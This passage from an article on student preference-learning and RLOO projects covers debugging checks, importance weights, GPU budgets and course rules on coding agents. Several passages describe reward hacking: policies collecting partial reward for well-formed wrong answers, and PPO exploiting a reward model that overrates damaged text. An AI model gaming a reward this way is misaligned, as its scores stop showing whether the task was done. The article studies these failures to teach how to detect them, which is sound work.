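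A student can check for swapped preference labels by scoring 100 pairs with a public reward model. If the chosen answer scores higher in only 30 of them, the two columns are probably swapped. Overfitting ten pairs doesn't catch this mistake, because a model can memorise swapped labels as easily as correct ones.

For SFT, the student should also generate from the model after it has memorised ten answers. The model should reproduce each answer and then stop. If it keeps writing, the loss probably omits the end-of-text token.

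CS336, Stanford's course on building language models from scratch, has an optional assignment on preference learning, *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025). Its public code includes automated tests for the data loader and the DPO loss. The assignment also asks students to count the answers that their scoring program fails to parse, and to read some of them. Without this check, students could mistake a parser that rejects correct answers for a weak model.

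### Unstable optimization

Two Stanford projects from 2026 show how instability can appear in training logs. Both trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B with RLOO on Countdown, where a rule assigns a reward of 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a well-formed but wrong one, and 0 if the answer tags are missing.

Akshar Sarvesh, in *Preference Optimization and Curriculum RLOO for Countdown Reasoning*, had an average score stuck at about 0.4, roughly where preference training had left the model. The fault lay in the importance weights. RLOO code often updates the policy after it has generated the answers, so it multiplies each answer's update by

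w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

where μ is the policy that wrote the answer. The weight covers the whole answer, so small changes compound. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, and that one answer can dominate the batch. When Sarvesh limited the weights to between 0.5 and 2, the score rose to about 0.6.

Yuchi Hsu and Ryan He switched importance weights off altogether. With the same learning rate, group size and number of updates, they reached 0.64, according to their model card on Hugging Face. They started from an SFT model, while Sarvesh started from one with further preference training, and each result comes from a single run tested on 50 prompts. Even so, both results suggest that the weights caused the earlier plateau.

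The average weight is a useful early warning because its correct value is known. The expected weight over answers sampled from μ is Σ μ(y) × π(y)/μ(y) = Σ π(y) = 1. Jerry Li generated answers with a separate copy of the policy in *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*. When that copy was never updated, the average weight drifted down to about 0.5, and the largest weight hit its cap of 10 in about 30% of batches. Refreshing the copy every 25 updates reduced that share to about 5%, and each refresh took less than a second.

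The fix didn't raise the score in a short run of 300 updates. The run with refreshes scored 0.438 and the run without them scored 0.477, but one seed and 50 prompts are too few to tell which is better. An average weight far from 1 is a reason to investigate, but a weak predictor of the final result.

Another sign is a high share of prompts on which every answer earns the same reward, since RLOO learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight of its attempts will fail 66% of the time. A flat reward curve may therefore mean only that the problems are too hard.

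A useful check before a full run is to do 20 updates with the learning rate set to zero. The KL divergence should start at zero and stay there, every importance weight should be 1, and only the reward should vary, because the prompts change. If the KL divergence starts at half a nat, the code may have loaded the wrong reference model, left dropout on or formatted the prompt in two different ways. Tiny deviations from zero and 1 are normal when separate programs generate the text and train on it.

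The second test is a very easy reward, such as a point for using the word "blue" when responding to a prompt about colours. RLOO should learn it within a few dozen updates. If it doesn't, tuning beta on the real task wastes GPU time.

Knowing a loss's starting value also helps prevent misreadings. Before RLOO, Jerry Li trained with IPO, whose loss in this version is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the gap between the two log-ratios in nats. Since h starts at zero, the loss starts at 1 for β = 0.5 and at 25 for β = 0.1. Li took final losses of about 3.1 and 22.3 as a sign that the run at 0.5 had trained better. But if the logs use that formula, the loss had tripled at 0.5 and dropped slightly at 0.1. The average h was still moving towards its target, so h presumably varied a lot between pairs. The run at 0.5 scored best, but it beat the closest run at 0.1 from the same starting model by only three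 correct answers in 400, and the two runs also differed in learning rate and number of passes.

### Runs that succeed on the wrong measure

These failures are the hardest to notice because the main curve looks good. In Sarvesh's project, RLOO raised the share of correct answers from 28.5% after SFT to 59.5%, but the share of responses with no answer tags nearly doubled, from 9.4% to 18.2%. The average score doesn't show this increase because the gain in correct answers is much larger.

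After RLOO training, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26% to 64%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 76%. Training apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The results give little evidence that it learned to solve new ones, so they don't support the claim that training "taught the model to reason."

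Sometimes the mistake is in the measurement. Hsu and He's model card gives 0.6407 as both the average score and the share of problems solved on the first attempt. Recomputing the share from their raw counts, which takes a minute, gives 491 correct answers out of 800, or 0.614. The higher figure includes the 0.1 points awarded for each well-formed wrong answer.

Another metric, such as answer length or the share of unparsable answers, usually gives the earliest warning of failure by getting worse while the reward rises.

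A student using a learned reward can also test the reward model before training a policy on it. The student takes 100 ordinary answers, damages them by deleting the spaces or repeating the last sentence ten times, and scores both versions. If the damaged versions often score higher, PPO is likely to exploit the same weakness. This test might have exposed the problem behind the collapsed Pythia runs, but it detects only the faults that someone thought to test for.

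### A budget of 600 GPU hours

Stanford's 2025 estimate of 200 GPU hours per student gives a team of three 600 hours, at about 50 cents each. One H100-hour at $3 costs as much as six of them. Suppose the team keeps 60 hours for homework and 60 for evaluation. The other 480 have to cover the following, measured in full-length runs:

| Purpose | Full-length runs |
|---|---|
| Four learning-rate pilots, each stopped after a quarter of a run | 1 |
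| Sweep over four values of beta, one seed each | 4 |
| Three new seeds at the chosen beta | 3 |
| Failed runs, assuming one for every two planned | 4 |
| Total | 12 |

The three seeds are new because the best run in a sweep probably won partly by luck. Splitting 480 hours at 50 cents each across twelve runs gives each run 40 hours, which is $20 or 6.7 H100-hours. The next table converts each target to these 50-cent hours, counting an hour on an RTX 4090, L4 or A10G as one. All totals are estimates.

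| Target | One run | Twelve runs | Fits in 480 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on film reviews | 0.7 | 8 | yes |
| PPO on GPT-2 with a classifier | 1 to 2 | 12 to 24 | yes |
| DPO for instructions | 2.7 | 33, plus 19 for SFT and control runs | yes |
| DPO overoptimization | 4 to 12 | 50 to 144 | yes |
| Best-of-n curves | one shared pool | 42 to 126 for the whole experiment | yes |
| PPO overoptimization, 410 million | 60 | 720 | only with fewer runs |
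| PPO on Reddit summaries, 1 billion | 138 to 390 | 1,700 to 4,700 | no |

PPO on GPT-2 small fits easily within the budget, so PPO itself isn't the obstacle, but the full plan no longer fits at 410 million parameters. A team could still complete the six runs suggested for that experiment, which take 360 hours, and have enough time left for two failed runs, but not for a sweep.

At a billion parameters, the budget covers one run at the high estimate or three at the low one, with almost nothing left for mistakes. To bring a run down to 40 hours, the team would have to cut the number of summaries it generates from a million to between 100,000 and 290,000. The shorter run would be a reasonable small experiment, but the policy might never drift far enough to show the collapse seen in the published runs.

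Time is also limited. Using 480 hours on a single card takes 20 days, but Stanford's teams had only 17 days after their milestone, so they would have needed to run several jobs at once. Faster cards save time but not necessarily money. At the March 2026 prices listed by Stanford CS336, $4.99 to $7.49 an hour for a B200, the team's $300 buys only 40 to 60 hours. The course recommends checking code on a CPU first.

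### From preferences to rules

Stanford's 2025 default project treated UltraFeedback and Countdown equally. In Stanford CS224R's list of 2026 projects, almost all the default projects are about Countdown. Most try to improve RLOO by choosing better training problems, reusing old answers or giving the model tools.

The list gives no reason for the change, but student reports show what changed. Kaushik and Goyal (2026), in *Test-Time Selection and Curriculum Learning for RL Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared SFT, IPO and RLOO, the same three stages as Sarvesh and Jerry Li. IPO had replaced DPO. Students could also start from an official SFT model and ready-made preference pairs. In 2025, they had to build the Countdown pairs themselves by sampling two answers from their own SFT model, scoring both with the rule and dropping ties. The new arrangement removes two early chances to get the data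 wrong, which may have been part of the motive.

CS336 had already made preference learning optional. *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) required students to work on competition maths with checkable answers. They fine-tuned a model on solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and then improved it with GRPO and with expert iteration, which repeatedly samples solutions and trains on the correct ones. DPO appeared only in the supplement, which used an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 70-billion-parameter judge. Running the judge required two GPUs, each with more memory than the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100.

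In spring 2026, Stanford CS336 again required reinforcement learning on maths problems and left DPO in an "Optional Part 2". Students had two weeks for the assignment. The course still included a lecture on RLHF, two days before the one on checkable rewards. Greg Durrett's spring 2026 course, *Building LLM Reasoners*, also teaches reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but Ohio State University kept DPO compulsory that term.

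### What a checkable reward gains and loses

Countdown is a practical choice because a short program marks each answer exactly. A team can therefore test every checkpoint without a judge model, and a reward model can't be the cause of a falling score. RLOO also fits the compute budget. Jerry Li's 500 updates took about 6.5 hours on one 24 GB A10G card, so the twelve-run plan would use about 78 of the 480 hours.

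The gains are also large enough to see in a small test. Sarvesh's first-attempt rate rose by 38 percentage points on 50 problems, which is several times the standard error.

That advantage disappears when students compare one version of RLOO with another, as most of the 2026 projects do. Sarvesh found that starting with easier problems raised the average score from 0.617 to as much as 0.652. Jerry Li tried four adaptive ways of choosing problems and found no benefit over choosing them at random. Both used one seed per method and 50 test problems, too few to tell whether a curriculum helps.

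The main drawback of Countdown is that it has no learned reward. There are no annotators who disagree and no reward model that overrates long answers, so students cannot study reward-model overoptimization. A policy can still exploit the scoring rule by collecting 0.1 points for well-formed but wrong answers, but students can fix this by editing one line of the scoring program, which is not possible with a reward model that has learned to give high scores to text without spaces.

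A team could put the learned reward back by sampling answers to Countdown problems, marking them with the rule, fitting a small reward model to those marks and running RLOO against the model's scores. The rule would then serve as the gold score, without the doubts that surround a gold reward model. Small models are poor at arithmetic, so the reward model should make plenty of mistakes for the policy to exploit. Two sizes of training set with three seeds each would take about 39 GPU hours at Jerry Li's speed, plus a little for the reward models. I think this is the best use of the new assignment for anyone interested in overoptimization.

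At least two of the 2026 projects went in this direction, judging by their titles. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* is one. The other, which won an honourable mention, is about when it is safe to train against a correctness probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Neither would replace work with human preference data, since the errors come from a model's weak arithmetic rather than from what people like to read.

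### Training services and coding agents

Students at Ohio State University used Tinker, a paid service that handles the training as well as the hardware. Tinker avoids most installation problems and removes the memory limit that rules out larger models on a 24-gigabyte card. The university also planned to supply starter code for SFT, DPO, reward models and evaluation. With both, students could spend more of the term on experiments.

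Tinker doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to support a claim. It charges by the token, so a run with a broken data loader costs as much as a working one. Generating a million Reddit summaries of 53 tokens each takes 53 million tokens, not counting the posts or the training passes. Tinker also trains only low-rank adapters, so it can't exactly replicate experiments that trained all the weights.

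Coding agents save time rather than compute. They can write the ten-pair test, update an old training script or plot 40 log files in minutes. But a team that has working code in two days instead of two weeks still has 480 GPU hours and still needs three seeds and enough test prompts. The saved time is most valuable if the team uses it to read answers and stop bad runs early. An agent that launches sweeps unattended could use up the credit faster. The course documents set rules for these tools but give no measurements of how much time they save.

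Rules on AI tools vary widely, even within one university. In 2025, CS 224R lifted its ban for the extension, letting students use AI to write routine code if they wrote the core algorithms themselves and documented the help. Ohio State University lets students use AI to write parts of their code and debug it, but discourages extensive use. One Stanford course page forbids AI-written code and any work by agents, and sets an automatic zero for a plausible violation. Another Stanford page allows AI to write and debug code if students document substantial use and can explain everything they submit.

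CS336 lets students ask AI agents about concepts and low-level programming. *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026) tells agents not to write Python, edit a student's files, run commands or implement reinforcement learning methods. They may explain error messages and suggest checks on tiny inputs, which covers most of the cheap tests above. According to AI Beat (2026), the course puts these instructions in a file that coding tools such as Claude Code load automatically. Students can delete the file or use another tool, and nobody has measured whether the instructions help them learn.

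Agents' debugging advice needs checking too. In one of the guidelines' examples of good help, a student asks how to speed up a slow tokenizer, and the agent instead gives advice about communication between GPUs.
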